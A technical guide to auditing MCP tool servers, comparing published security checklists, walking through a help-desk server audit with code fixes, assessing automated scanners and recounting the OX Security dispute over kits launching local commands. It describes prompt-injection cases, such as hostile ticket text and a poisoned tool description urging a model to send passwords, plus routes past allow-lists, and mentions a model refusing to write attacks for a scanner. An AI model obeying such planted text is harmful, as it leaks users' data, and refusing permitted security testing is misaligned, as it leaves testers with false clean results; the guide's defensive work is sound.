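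OWASP's *A Practical Guide for Secure MCP Server Development* (2026), written for architects and developers who build servers, ends with a "minimum bar" of controls that a server should have before it goes into production. The OWASP MCP Top 10, which OWASP still labels a beta, describes the main risks.

The NSA guidance discussed earlier makes nine recommendations. The remaining list, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), sorts nearly forty threats into twelve categories and suggests controls for them. The coalition is an industry group whose contributors include staff of Anthropic, Google, IBM and Nvidia.

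| List | Size | Closest it comes to asking whether a tool should exist | What most of it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP development guide, minimum bar | 5 points | Formal approval of each tool | Login, isolation, validation, deployment |
| OWASP third-party guide | 3 principles | Understanding the server's privileges | Restricting and watching the server |
| OWASP MCP Top 10 (beta) | 10 risks | Permissions that grow over time | Attacks, coding faults and missing controls |
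| NSA guidance | 9 recommendations | Denying access that a server does not require | Validation, sandboxing, logging, patching |
| Coalition for Secure AI paper | 12 categories | One narrow purpose for each tool | Identity, integrity, transport, supply chain |

### How far the lists lean towards the build

The coalition gives the clearest advice on design. It recommends that each tool have a single, clearly defined purpose and prefers a tool that executes a prepared statement to one that executes any SQL. It also lists "overreliance on the LLM" as a threat, meaning that developers build overly permissive tools and assume the model will call them safely. Even if one model does, an operator may later switch to a weaker one. But the section on tool design in the coalition's 26-page paper is only three paragraphs long.

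The minimum bar has less on whether a tool should exist. Bastion's *OWASP MCP Security Guide* summarises its five points as identity and policy enforcement, isolation, controlled tooling, schema validation, and hardened deployment with oversight. FlowHunt's *MCP Security Checklist* divides them into 15 items and gives a test for each. None of the 15 covers whether the agent's job requires the tool. The item that calls for exposing only what is "minimal, necessary" applies to the fields in a tool's definition, not the number of tools. Another item requires formal approval but gives no criterion for it. Bastion, which sells compliance services, suggests code review, dependency scanning and security sign-off, so the approval mainly checks how the tool was built.

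A raw SQL tool, for example, could have proper login, short-lived tokens, a signed definition, an accurate description, a hardened container and complete logs. The only serious obstacle on FlowHunt's list would be the item on inputs, which tests whether the server rejects or escapes SQL injection text. That test makes no sense for a tool whose every valid argument is SQL, so a reviewer could mark the item "not applicable" and approve the tool.

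FlowHunt also advises that any failure in identity or isolation should block release, but that the organisation may accept other failures if it documents a timeline for fixing them. Bastion's account of the minimum bar has no such rule, so it is probably FlowHunt's own. It is a poor rule for tool servers, because command injection counts as a validation failure, so a server with that bug could go live on a promise to fix it.

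Two of the NSA's nine recommendations bear on design. One is to group tools by the sensitivity of their data, so that tools for public weather data stay separate from tools for health records. The other is to block a server's access to any files and networks it does not need. An adopter could follow both fully without considering whether the agent needs a given tool. The remaining seven concern choosing maintained projects, validating parameters, signing messages, filtering outputs, logging, patching, and scanning the network for unapproved servers.

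No entry in OWASP's MCP Top 10 clearly covers a tool that was too powerful from the start, although OWASP's list for language models covers it as excessive functionality. The closest MCP entry, *Privilege Escalation via Scope Creep* (2025), describes how people widen a tool's initially small permissions, for convenience or by accident, until a low-risk automation can do serious damage.

Some of this leaning is unavoidable, because a list written for every organisation cannot specify which tools one particular help desk needs, though it can require every server that opens files to check its paths. The lists are still useful for most of an audit, but an organisation that adopts one has to add its own check of whether each tool is needed.

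### A combined checklist

The checklist below takes most of its checks from the published lists and adds separate steps for whether each tool is needed and what tools can do in combination. The steps are in an order meant to avoid wasted work.

| Step | Question | Evidence to demand | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory and purpose | What does the server offer, who is responsible for it, and what is the agent's job? | The tool list that the running server returns, its version, a named owner, the job written as tasks, and the deployment policy | The server offers a tool that its documentation omits, or nobody is responsible for it |
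| 2. Need | Which task would fail without this tool? | A named task for each tool, and the reason a narrower tool would not do | "It might be useful" |
| 3. Identity and permissions | Whose authority does each call use, and what else does that authority allow? | Token tests with two users, the credential's actual permissions, and the sandbox settings | One administrator key serves everyone |
| 4. Confirmation | What happens between a high-impact call and its effect? | A trial of each such action, showing what the user sees | The user can switch the prompt off, or it hides the recipient |
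| 5. Combinations | What can the agent do with all its tools together? | A table of every connected tool's capabilities, including the host's own tools | Private data, hostile text and a way out are all present |
| 6. Handler code and live tests | Can any argument get past a limit in the contract? | The source code of the installed version, with hostile calls and their results | The tool returns an invented phrase from a forbidden file |
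| 7. Description and behaviour | Does the tool do what its description states, and nothing else? | The description beside a list of observed effects | A "read-only" tool changes a record |
| 8. Dependencies and provenance | Who wrote, built and hosts the code that runs? | The package's hash, a list of pinned dependencies, and a vulnerability scan | The installed package differs from the source the reviewer read |
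| 9. Logging | Could an investigator reconstruct a harmful call? | The complete log entries for one test call | The entries omit the user or the arguments |

### Why need comes before testing

Nobody has to test, patch or monitor a tool that the organisation has removed. Removing open-ended tools saves the most work because they take the most effort to test, and they are usually the hardest to justify keeping. Removal also leaves fewer combinations of tools to check. Removing one tool from a server of six, for example, cuts the number of ordered pairs from 30 to 20.

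Testing first can also mislead people. If a reviewer spends a week on a SQL tool and a programmer fixes four bugs in it, the tool will look safer and someone will want to keep it because of the work put into it, even though it may still let the agent read every table.

Servers already in use are an exception to this order. If a live server lets strangers run commands, the operator should disconnect it immediately and discuss afterwards whether its tools are needed. The reviewer may also have to examine a tool that the organisation plans to remove, because an attacker could already have used it. Otherwise, the order matters most at the start. Once the reviewers know which tools will stay, one can check dependencies while another tests handlers. Any new or redesigned tool starts at the first step.

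### Notes on the steps

**Inventory and purpose.** The reviewer should fetch the tool list with an ordinary program instead of an agent, which a poisoned tool description could influence. The coalition recommends a central inventory that records each server's version, owner and purpose, and the NSA would add patch history and known security problems. For an audit, the purpose should be a list of specific tasks, such as "answer the customer whose ticket is open", because a broad label like "customer support" could justify almost any tool.

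**Need.** The reviewer should ask which current task each tool and permission serves. Microsoft's *Privilege Escalation via Scope Creep* gives the example of a server that checked code quality and needed only to read repositories. Its team later gave it write access for a feature that updated README files, then dropped the feature but left the permission. An attacker who had phished a developer's credentials could then alter production code. The reviewer should record the task so that someone can withdraw the tool or permission when the task ends.

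**Identity and permissions.** FlowHunt suggests making a call with a valid token, waiting until the token expires, and calling again. The second call should fail. Some servers check a token only once and keep using the result, so a single successful login test doesn't show that the server rejects expired tokens.

The published lists are partly out of date. Every guide that carries a date appeared before July 2026, when MCP removed sessions, and the minimum bar still requires isolated sessions with reliable cleanup. Data could still leak between users, so the reviewer should test whether one user can read another's data through shared caches, temporary files or the identifiers that replaced sessions. MCP has also deprecated dynamic client registration, which the coalition recommends where clients cannot be registered in advance.

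The guidance on secrets also conflicts. According to Bastion, OWASP's guide says never to keep them in environment variables, whereas MCP recommends that local servers take credentials from the environment. A launcher can largely satisfy both rules by fetching the secret from a vault and passing it to the server at startup, which keeps it out of configuration files. Bastion reports that 48% of the popular servers it analysed recommend plaintext configuration files or environment variables for secrets. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines a clearly bad practice with one that MCP recommends.

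The audit should check how well the sandbox isolates the server, not just whether it runs in a container. The minimum bar is a container without administrator rights and with restricted network access. The coalition warns that containers are not a strong security boundary and suggests additional isolation, such as gVisor or Kata Containers. An ordinary container may be enough for a server that only searches tickets, but a server that runs generated code should have the additional isolation.

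**Confirmation.** The current Model Context Protocol specification recommends that applications show users which tools they expose to the model. The coalition points out that users can generally disable confirmation prompts. It suggests that the organisation lock the host's settings or that the server request confirmation itself through a feature called elicitation. The reviewer should try to disable the prompt as an ordinary user.

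Bastion notes that OWASP's guide recommends human approval for high-risk actions but does not rank actions by risk. Bastion proposes no approval for reading data that isn't sensitive, a preview with the option to cancel for ordinary changes, and explicit approval for deleting data, sending messages outside the organisation or accessing sensitive data. This is a reasonable starting point, although reading data that isn't sensitive can still bring hostile instructions into the agent's context.

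The auditor checks for dangerous combinations of tools after reviewing need and permissions, because either review can remove such a combination with little effort. This check comes before detailed testing because it may lead the organisation to remove another tool.

**Handler code and live tests.** According to the coalition, developers wrongly assume that input is safe once it has passed through a model. The reviewer should test every parameter, including optional ones that look unimportant. The NSA describes a math tool that receives a valid-looking expression while an attacker uses a separate `context` parameter to open files.

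**Description and behaviour.** The reviewer compares the tool's description with its effects in testing and checks the description for instructions to the model. These instructions can look harmless. In Bastion's example, a database tool's description recommends including all environment variables and connection strings "for optimal performance". A model that followed this advice would send passwords to the tool.

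**Dependencies and provenance.** A tool can match its description and still be malicious. SC Media describes an open-source email server that secretly sent its users' messages to an attacker. Forwarding mail was part of the tool's stated purpose, so the behaviour did not stand out. The reviewer should therefore check where a server's traffic goes. The NSA recommends an outgoing proxy that permits traffic only to specific destinations.

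The hosting company matters too. SC Media reports another case, in which a path traversal flaw at the hosting service Smithery exposed a token with broad control over more than 3,000 MCP servers. Reviewing any one server's source code would not have revealed the flaw. The coalition recommends using, where possible, a server run by the company whose service it connects to, such as GitHub's own server for GitHub.

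The minimum bar also includes cryptographically signed tool definitions, but Bastion notes that MCP has no built-in way to sign them. A practical substitute is to store a hash of the approved definitions and of the installed package. A hash is a short value that changes if the content changes, so the operator can use it to detect an alteration, but not to tell who made the original.

**Logging.** The NSA recommends recording each call's exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. The coalition would also record the prompt that led to the call. The server normally doesn't receive that prompt, so the host has to log it, and the two logs need a shared identifier. To test the logs, the reviewer can make one call and ask a colleague to work out from them who did what, and why. Logs of exact parameters will contain private data, so the reviewer should check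 who can read them.

### A help-desk server with six tools

Suppose a company that sells coffee machines wants an AI assistant for its support staff. When an employee opens a ticket, the assistant looks up the customer's earlier tickets, checks the company's public help articles and writes a reply. If the machine has an unusual fault, the assistant also saves a report for the engineers.

The policy lets the assistant read only the current customer's tickets and the help articles. The assistant may reply only to that customer, and only after the employee has approved the text. It may create new reports but not change other files. The ticket page gives the server a token that identifies the employee and the customer.

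The reviewer starts with an inventory and asks the support manager what each tool is for.

| Tool | Description | Task |
|---|---|---|
| `search_tickets` | "Search the current customer's tickets." | Find earlier complaints |
| `read_ticket` | "Read one of the current customer's tickets." | Understand the problem |
| `send_reply` | "Send a reply to the given email address." | Answer the customer |
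| `run_sql` | "Run any SQL query on the help-desk database." | None; a developer used it for debugging |
| `fetch_url` | "Fetch any web address." | Read help articles |
| `export_report` | "Save a report at the given path in the shared folder, replacing any existing file." | Tell engineers about a fault |

The reviewer can decide on two tools before opening any code by asking whether a task needs them. No task requires `run_sql`, so the company removes it. The coalition cites a similar case involving the database company Supabase, in which researchers used text in a support ticket to get a coding assistant to expose private tables. The help desk needs its articles but not the rest of the web, so a programmer replaces `fetch_url` with `read_help_article`, which accepts only an article number. The reviewer then checks the new tool from the first step.

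Next, the reviewer finds that the server's database account can read and change every table. The remaining tools only need to read tickets and add replies, so the operator creates an account limited to those operations. The reviewer also finds that employees can turn off the prompt that the host shows before a reply goes out. The policy requires approval, so the ticket page will now hold every reply until the employee approves it there.

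In the combinations step, the reviewer considers a stranger who opens a ticket containing hidden instructions. The assistant reads the ticket, has access to private data and can send email. The `send_reply` tool accepts any address, but restricting it to the customer who opened the ticket would not stop this attack, because that customer is the attacker. The attacker could still receive other customers' data if the assistant could read it.

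Whether it can depends on `read_ticket`. Its description covers only the current customer's tickets, but its handler never checks whose ticket it is opening:

```python
def read_ticket(ticket_id):
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE id = ?", (ticket_id,)
    ).fetchone()
```

The reviewer opens a test ticket as customer A and requests a ticket that belongs to customer B. The server returns it, which confirms an implementation bug. In the repaired version, `caller` comes from the verified token:

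```python
def read_ticket(ticket_id, caller):
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT title, messages FROM tickets "
        "WHERE id = ? AND customer_id = ?",
        (ticket_id, caller.customer_id)
    ).fetchone()
```

This query also returns only the title and the messages. The original returned every column, including private staff notes that an attacker could have asked to have included in a reply.

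By contrast, `search_tickets` passes. It takes the customer's identity from the token and sends the search text to the database separately from the query. The reviewer tests it with two customers and with an apostrophe in the search text, and both tests give the right results.

The last tool, `export_report`, has both a design flaw and a bug. The design flaw is that its description allows it to replace any file in the shared folder, which contains the engineers' reports and the standard replies that staff send to customers. An attacker could use it to change the phone number in the refund letter. The bug is that the handler accepts `..` in the path, so it can also write outside the shared folder. A path check would fix the bug but leave the refund letter exposed. It would be better to change the tool so that it accepts only a report name, creates a new file in a separate reports folder and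 refuses to overwrite anything.

The installed package matches the source, and a scan finds no known vulnerabilities in its dependencies. The log records only the time and the tool's name, so the reviewer adds a finding about that too.

| Tool | Finding | Class | Repair | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_tickets` | None | Pass | None | None |
| `read_ticket` | Returns any customer's ticket | Bug | Also match the customer in the token, and return only the title and messages | Customer A cannot read B's ticket but can read their own, without staff notes |
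| `send_reply` | Sends to any address, and employees can disable approval | Design flaw | Take the address from the ticket, and hold the reply for approval on the ticket page | A direct call sends nothing before approval, then reaches only the test customer |
| `run_sql` | Gives access to the whole database, and no task needs it | Design flaw | Remove it from the server | It is missing from the tool list, and a direct call fails |
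| `fetch_url` | Reaches any address, though the task needs only help articles | Design flaw | Replace it with `read_help_article` | The old tool is gone, and the new one rejects anything but a valid article number |
| `export_report` | Can replace standard replies | Design flaw | Create new files only, in a separate folder | An existing file stays unchanged, and an ordinary report succeeds |
| `export_report` | Can write outside the shared folder | Bug | Accept a name instead of a path | Calls with `..` or a full path create no file |
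| Whole server | Database account can change every table | Operational weakness | Issue an account with only the permissions needed | A test deletion with the new account fails |
| Whole server | Log omits users and arguments | Operational weakness | Record both, and restrict who can read the log | A colleague can reconstruct a test call |

After the repairs, the stranger's ticket can still influence what the assistant writes in a reply or a report. The reply can contain only the stranger's own tickets and public articles, and an employee must approve it. A false report could waste an engineer's time. If the engineers later connect an agent that reads these reports, the stranger's instructions could reach that agent, so the reviewer records this as a condition of use.

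### Writing a finding that an approver can use

The person who approves a server may not be a programmer. "SQL tool: high severity" does not tell that person what could happen, who can prevent it or what decision is necessary. A finding should begin with the harm and end with the decision. For the design flaw in `export_report`, the reviewer could write:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Harm | A customer's ticket can cause the assistant to overwrite the standard letters that staff send to customers. |
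| Where | `export_report`, version 1.4.2, in the customer-support deployment. |
| Contract | The description allows any path in the shared folder and allows replacement of existing files. |
| Policy | The assistant may create new reports but may not change other files. |
| Evidence | On a test copy, a direct call replaced `refund.txt` in all five attempts. Instructions in a ticket got the assistant to make that call in one attempt out of five. |
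| Class | Design flaw. The code did what the description allows. |
| Repair | The server team changes the tool so that it only creates new files in a separate reports folder. |
| Retest | Request a report with an existing name. The call must fail and the existing file must stay unchanged. Then save a report under a new name, which must work. |
| Remaining risk | An attacker can still cause the assistant to save a false report. |
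| Decision | Keep the tool switched off until it passes the retest. |

The evidence lists the results of the direct calls separately from those of the attack through the model. If it included only the attack through the model, which succeeded one time in five, an approver might underestimate the risk. An attacker can keep trying, and the direct calls show what the tool allows once the model complies.

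The reviewer should write up the bug in the same tool as a separate finding, because it needs its own retest and a single "fixed" label could hide that a programmer repaired only the path check. The two findings should refer to each other, since the same redesign may resolve both. Findings should also leave out working passwords and customer data, because many people may read the report.

Reviewers using FlowHunt's checklist mark each item as a pass, a failure or not applicable. An audit also needs a "not tested" mark, recorded with the reason. If the reviewer had no second customer account, for example, the approver should know that nobody has checked whether customers can read one another's tickets.

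## How far can automated scanners be trusted?

A scanner can check thousands of servers in the time a reviewer needs to work through the checklist for one, but tests of the common scanners have found many false alarms and many missed attacks. A passed scan is therefore not enough to justify approving a server. How far a result can be trusted depends on what the scanner read, how it decided what to flag and how common real problems are.

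### What scanners read and how they judge it

A scanner can read a server's tool descriptions, read its source code, or start the server and watch what it does. Sometimes only the descriptions are available. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* counted 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry, of which 3,007 (16%) were remote services with no published package or link to source code.

Scanners judge this material in three main ways:

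- **Fixed patterns.** The scanner searches for text that often signals danger, such as `subprocess.run` in code or a command to the model in a description. This is fast and gives the same answer every time, but a match does not show that an attacker could do any harm.
- **Data-flow analysis.** The scanner follows each argument through the code to see whether it can reach a dangerous operation unchecked. In the first `ping` tool shown earlier, it would trace `address` into the shell command. It recognises only the dangerous operations that its makers have listed.
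- **A language model.** The model reads the material and gives an opinion. It can interpret wording that no pattern anticipated, but its answer may change from one run or one model to the next.

Many scanners combine these methods. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that starts with quick pattern checks, then runs a classifier trained on MCP attacks, and uses a language model to help settle uncertain cases. According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of MCP defences, Cisco's scanner combines pattern rules, a language model and the company's own heuristics.

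| Scanner | What it reads | How it judges |
|---|---|---|
| mcp-scan (Invariant Labs) | Tool descriptions, after launching the server | Patterns, and possible data flows between tools |
| MCP Scanner (Cisco) | Descriptions, or source code in its "behavioral" mode | Patterns and a language model; data-flow analysis in behavioral mode |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Configuration files and source code | Language-model agents |
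| MCPSafetyScanner | A running server | Language-model agents that probe it, research threats and write a report |
| mcp-sec-audit | Python code and descriptions, and optionally a server running in a sandbox | Keywords, and a monitor that records what the server does |
| VIPER-MCP | Source code, then a running server | Data-flow analysis, then attacks through an agent |

### A scan that flags nearly everything

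Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, ran existing scanners on a collection of 64,611 different servers, of which more than 37,288 can be tested while running. They used AI agents to install public repositories and make the repairs needed to get them working. The scanners reported 96.89% of servers as risky.

Chen and colleagues call these signals unreliable because fewer than half the alerts in a sample they checked by hand were correct, and the scanners' results were clearly inconsistent with one another. In their abstract, they don't quantify the disagreement or state whether one alert from one scanner was enough to count a server as risky. If so, each scanner may have flagged a much smaller share of servers on its own.

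Two scanners can find mostly different problems even when their alerts are correct. When Zha and colleagues compared AI-Infra-Guard and SCAN-MCP on 100 servers, the scanners together found 148 confirmed single-tool problems, but only 27 of these (18%) appeared in both sets of results.

The share of servers flagged also varies widely. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) describes a scanner that puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band, and cites another study whose tool flagged 833 of 67,057 servers (1.2%) as vulnerable. SecurityBrief US reports a scan by the company Island in which 49% of server builds produced at least one finding. When the researchers counted only findings from the rules they had prioritised for security review, the share of the same builds with a finding fell to 36%.

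### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 10% of servers are truly dangerous, and that a scanner catches all of them while flagging 96.89% of servers overall. The 10% is an assumption, not a finding from the study. The share of flags that are right is then:

```text
share dangerous × share of those caught ÷ share flagged
= 0.10 × 1.00 ÷ 0.9689
= 0.103, or about 10.3%
```

Of 1,000 servers, 100 are dangerous. The scanner flags 969, including all 100 dangerous servers and 869 that are not dangerous. A flag therefore raises the chance that a server is dangerous only from 10% to 10.3%.

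The 31 unflagged servers are all safe only because the example assumes the scanner catches every dangerous server. If it flagged the same number of servers but missed three of the 100 dangerous ones, three of the 31 unflagged servers (9.7%) would be dangerous, almost the same share as before the scan.

This calculation counts servers, but Chen and colleagues counted alerts in their manual check. An alert can correctly report a minor weakness, so many alerts could be correct even if few servers were seriously dangerous.

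### Attacks that scanners miss

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, tested for the opposite error, missing a real attack. They generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack, and ran two scanners on them. A scanner succeeded only if it identified the attack itself, so an unrelated warning about the same server did not count.

The first scanner, mcp-scan, detected four of the 120 servers, all with poisoned tool descriptions. It did little to check other parts of a server, such as its startup code. The second, AI-Infra-Guard, detected 63 of the 110 servers in 11 of the categories and did poorly in the twelfth, in which a server's ready-made prompts distort what the user asked for. It detected all ten servers with malicious startup code, but only four of the ten with poisoned tool descriptions and none of the ten with deceptive information about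 the server as a whole.

The generator assembled the 120 servers from a small stock of parts, including five malicious launch commands and ten malicious tools. The tests were therefore not independent, and a scanner that missed one part could fail on several servers. Also, AI-Infra-Guard ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

Researchers have since tested newer scanners, but on ordinary servers with accidental bugs. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on malicious servers. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) compares three scanners, all using GPT-5.4, on 130 servers with known vulnerabilities, such as command injection and path traversal, and 130 in which two experts had found no exploitable bugs of this general kind. The last two columns below show what the results would imply if 10% of servers were vulnerable.

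| Scanner | Vulnerable servers flagged | Benign servers flagged | Chance that a flagged server is vulnerable | Chance that an unflagged server is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 of 130 | 56 of 130 | 8.5% | 11.1% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 35 of 130 | 32 of 130 | 10.8% | 9.7% |
| VIPER-MCP | 120 of 130 | 0 of 130 | 100% | 0.8% |

MCPSafetyScanner flagged more benign servers than vulnerable ones, so a flag in this test was slight evidence that a server was benign. Cisco's scanner did little better than chance. In this test it examined descriptions and server metadata, which normally do not show what the code does with an argument. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well it finds poisoned descriptions, one of its main purposes.

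Its behavioral mode does read the code, but it produced the two false reports in the comparison by Zha and colleagues. One flagged a harmless use of an API key, and the other flagged code that was not a tool.

VIPER-MCP's result is impressive, but the test set favored it, because its own earlier scans had discovered the bugs in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. If it found all of those again, it caught 53 of the other 63, or 84%. The ten it missed had kinds of bug it does not look for, such as SQL injection. It raised no false alarms on the 130 benign servers, but with a sample that small, its true false-alarm rate could still be around 2%. At that rate, nearly one flag in five would be wrong if 10% of servers were vulnerable.

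### What a scanner can report about design

A scanner can estimate what a tool's contract allows (C) from its description, and what the code allows (I) by reading or running it. But finding a design flaw also requires the organisation's policy (P), which a scanner normally doesn't have. It can list open-ended tools and broad permissions, but it has no information about the agent's job.

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, which lists a server's capabilities, such as reading files or running commands, adds them up into a risk score and suggests restrictions. In one example, a server meant to read local financial reports gets a "high" rating for reading files. The rating doesn't show whether the server should exist, but the accompanying advice to restrict which folders it can reach is sensible.

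mcp-sec-audit's list is more useful than its score. Its sandbox test gave five of nine deliberately vulnerable servers the same score of 60.7. One of the five had outdated packages and another imitated a trusted server's name, and these problems need quite different repairs. The evaluation included no safe servers, so it doesn't show how often the tool raises a false alarm.

Other scanners report a tool's ordinary functions as vulnerabilities. *MCP Safety Audit* (2025), which introduced MCPSafetyScanner, includes a sample report that lists `read_file`, `edit_file` and `list_directory` under "Unauthorized File Access and Modification". An attacker could misuse them, but whether the tools' access is unauthorised depends on the deployment. In *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt examined 33 servers and judged only six of 27 pattern matches to be genuine concerns. Nine of the 27 flagged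 things a browser tool was built to do, such as taking screenshots and running JavaScript.

A test for bugs correctly counts an alert about a powerful but bug-free tool as a false positive. In a design review, the same alert could be the most useful line in the report, because it draws attention to a tool that the job may not need. A scanner's false positive rate for bugs therefore does not measure how useful the scanner is for finding design flaws.

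### Language models as reviewers

Much of the evidence on language models concerns finding bugs, and how well the models do this varies greatly with the setup. When Oliveira and Fiser swept repositories, they asked a Gemini model to reassess its own reports critically, and it removed only about one in seven. Claude Haiku 4.5 then kept 438 reports from a sample, but people confirmed only 21% of those.

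In 56% of those 438 cases, the model had missed the context. For instance, it reported an SQL injection that would let an attacker write to a database, although the code already let callers do so elsewhere. The possible harm there comes from the tool's design, so patching the query would not remove it. The researchers had also told the model not to report missing authentication, but it did not follow that instruction in 17% of instances.

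Models can do better when the description contains most of what they need. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, a system called MCPSEC used GPT-5.4 to read the names, descriptions and schemas of 177 tools and look for those that could bring an attacker's instructions into the model's context. It flagged 143, including 94 of the 95 that the researchers later confirmed. A simpler agent flagged 98 tools and caught 81 of the 95. MCPSEC missed fewer partly because it flagged about four in five tools. Its exact error rate is unknown because the researchers could not safely test every tool.

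That work also calls a vulnerability necessary if every implementation that fits the available evidence has it, and plausible if at least one does. If a tool is described as running any SQL query, the vulnerability is necessary, because every faithful implementation lets the caller read whatever the tool's database account can read. An SQL injection bug in a document search tool is only plausible until the reviewer sees or tests the code. A model that reads only descriptions is therefore better placed to spot dangerous contracts than to confirm bugs.

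The choice of model can also determine whether a scan works at all. *VIPER-MCP* tested five models for writing and judging attacks on the 130 vulnerable servers. With GPT-5.4-mini, the scanner triggered vulnerabilities on between 83 and 88 servers, depending on which model acted as the agent under attack. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it did so on at most two, because the model refused to write the attacks. A scanner could easily report "no vulnerabilities found" after such refusals.

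None of these tests measures whether a model can judge which tools an agent needs, and there seems to be no published test that does. Researchers could build one by giving a model the agent's job, the deployment policy and the tool list, then comparing its verdicts with those of several people working independently. Newer models may do well, since the task is mostly careful reading. Until someone tests this, a model can suggest which tools look unnecessary, but a person who knows the job should decide.

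### How to use a scan result

The reviewer should run the scan in a sandbox because some scanners start the server. Zhao and colleagues point out that with mcp-scan, any malicious startup code runs before the scan finishes. The reviewer should then record the scanner's version, mode and model, and what the scanner read.

A record of what a scanner analysed helps show whether it found no problems or could not analyse the code. When Huang and colleagues ran the static part of mcp-sec-audit on seven vulnerable JavaScript servers, all seven scored 0.0 because it could not analyse JavaScript. Schipper found the same problem across a public index of servers. The index now shows "insufficient evidence" instead of a good grade when nobody has analysed a server's source, as was the case for 1,944 servers in September 2026.

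A reviewer can also add a tool with a known bug to a copy of the server and scan it. If the scanner misses the planted bug, the lack of warnings about the other tools is weak evidence that they are safe. If it finds the bug, the reviewer knows that the scanner can read this server's code, although it may still miss subtler faults.

Each alert then goes to the matching step of the checklist. The reviewer tries to reproduce a suspected bug, and asks which task needs a tool that the scanner has flagged as powerful. The help-desk server from the previous section shows what would remain for the reviewer to do:

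| Problem | Would a scan find it? | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| `run_sql` runs any query | Very likely, from the description | Ask which task needs it |
| `export_report` accepts `..` in a path | Probably, through data-flow analysis | Reproduce it on a copy |
| `export_report` can replace standard replies | Only in part: a scan can show that it overwrites files | Compare this with the policy |
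| `read_ticket` opens any customer's ticket | Probably not | Test it with two customer accounts |
| Employees can turn off the approval prompt | Not from the server, because the setting is in the host | Try to turn it off |

The `read_ticket` bug is hard for a scanner to find because its query is built safely and contains no suspicious operation. To detect the missing check, a scanner would need the rule that customers may not read one another's tickets. An organisation that relied on a clean scan could therefore remove `run_sql`, fix the path bug and still go live with a server that shows tickets to the wrong customers.

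## What happens when the maker says a reported flaw is intended behaviour?

When a reviewer reports a confirmed problem, some makers reply that the software is meant to work that way. They may be right, but the behaviour may still be unsafe in some deployments, and they often won't release a patch.

The largest dispute of this kind over MCP became public in April 2026. OX Security, which sells application security products, reported that MCP's official development kits start a local server by running whatever command the configuration contains. Anthropic said this behaviour was expected.

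### How a kit starts a local server

A host that uses a local server keeps a configuration entry naming a program and its arguments. For Ana's notes server, the entry could reach the Python kit in this form:

```python
StdioServerParameters(command="python", args=["notes_server.py"])
```

The kit launches the program with the host's privileges. Cantina, another security firm, traced these values through the Python and TypeScript kits and found that they go straight to the function that creates the process. The kit does not check that the program is a tool server. If the program is something else, the kit returns an error only after the command has run, according to CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026).

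Ana's entry is harmless because she wrote it. The danger begins when an application fills in the command or its arguments with text that a stranger can influence. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes four ways in which this happened:

- **An open form.** The application lets users add a server and runs the command they enter. LangFlow, an agent builder owned by IBM, did this without requiring a login.
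- **A leaky list.** The application permits only certain programs, but one of them can run other commands. OX got past the lists in two agent-building products, Flowise and Upsonic, in this way.
- **An injected entry.** Hostile text gets a coding assistant to add a server to its own configuration file. The assistant Windsurf then started that server without any further action by the user.
- **A hidden option.** The application's page offers only remote servers, but its backend still accepts a request to start a local one. The agent platforms Letta AI and DocsGPT both had this problem.

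According to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, the researchers ran commands on six live production platforms. That is much better evidence than the title's figure of 200,000 servers, which is an upper estimate.

### The case for changing the kits

*The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes two proposals that OX Security made to Anthropic. Developers could define the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from those, or the kits could require a setting, such as `allow_unsafe_command_execution=True`, before running an arbitrary command. OX argues that one change in the kits would protect every product built on them, whereas protection now depends on tens of thousands of developers each discovering the danger separately.

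The affected products support this argument. They come from many unrelated teams. Most of those teams did not filter commands, and the two that used lists of permitted programs still failed.

But those two failures are also a reason against putting such a list in the kits. Both lists permitted `npx`, a program that runs JavaScript packages and can also run other commands. A list in the kits would probably have to permit `npx` and `python` too, because many ordinary servers start with them. One library did adopt a default list, which llmist's *MCP Security* describes as "a necessary mitigation, not a sufficient one", since a permitted `npx` can still install a malicious package.

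The required setting is the better proposal. It would make developers notice the risk. It would also give auditors something to search for, as bdtechtalks points out in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. It would not stop an attack on a product whose developer had switched it on, and neither change would protect a product until its maker installed the new version of the kit.

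### The case for leaving them alone

This part of the kit exists to start programs. Penligent, a security vendor, says the danger lies in untrusted content reaching the function that launches them. The kit receives only text, which may have come from the machine's owner or from a stranger, and only the application can determine which. The kit also cannot check whether an unfamiliar program is a tool server without starting it.

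The security company ARMO compares the feature to `git clone` and `npm install`, which developers use to download outside code to their machines. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports the comparison but treats it as beside the point, because the issue is whether the designer of a risky default shares responsibility for the resulting mistakes. The comparison fits Ana, who chooses what to install on her own laptop, but it fits a public website much less well, because a visitor's command there runs on the operator's machine.

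Most of what is known about Anthropic's reasoning comes through OX. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* found that "expected" was the only word Anthropic had said on the record. According to OX, Anthropic's fuller position is that the launch method is a secure default and that developers must sanitise input. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes a statement to OX in which Anthropic rejected the report because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That reason applies to a coding assistant that asks before editing its configuration file, but not to the kits, which start the program without asking anyone.

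### What has changed since

MCP's maintainers knew that local servers were risky. Cantina quotes the notes of their meeting on 31 March 2026, two weeks before the dispute became public: "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution." MCP requires any client with one-click installation of local servers to show the exact command, mark it as potentially dangerous and get the user's approval.

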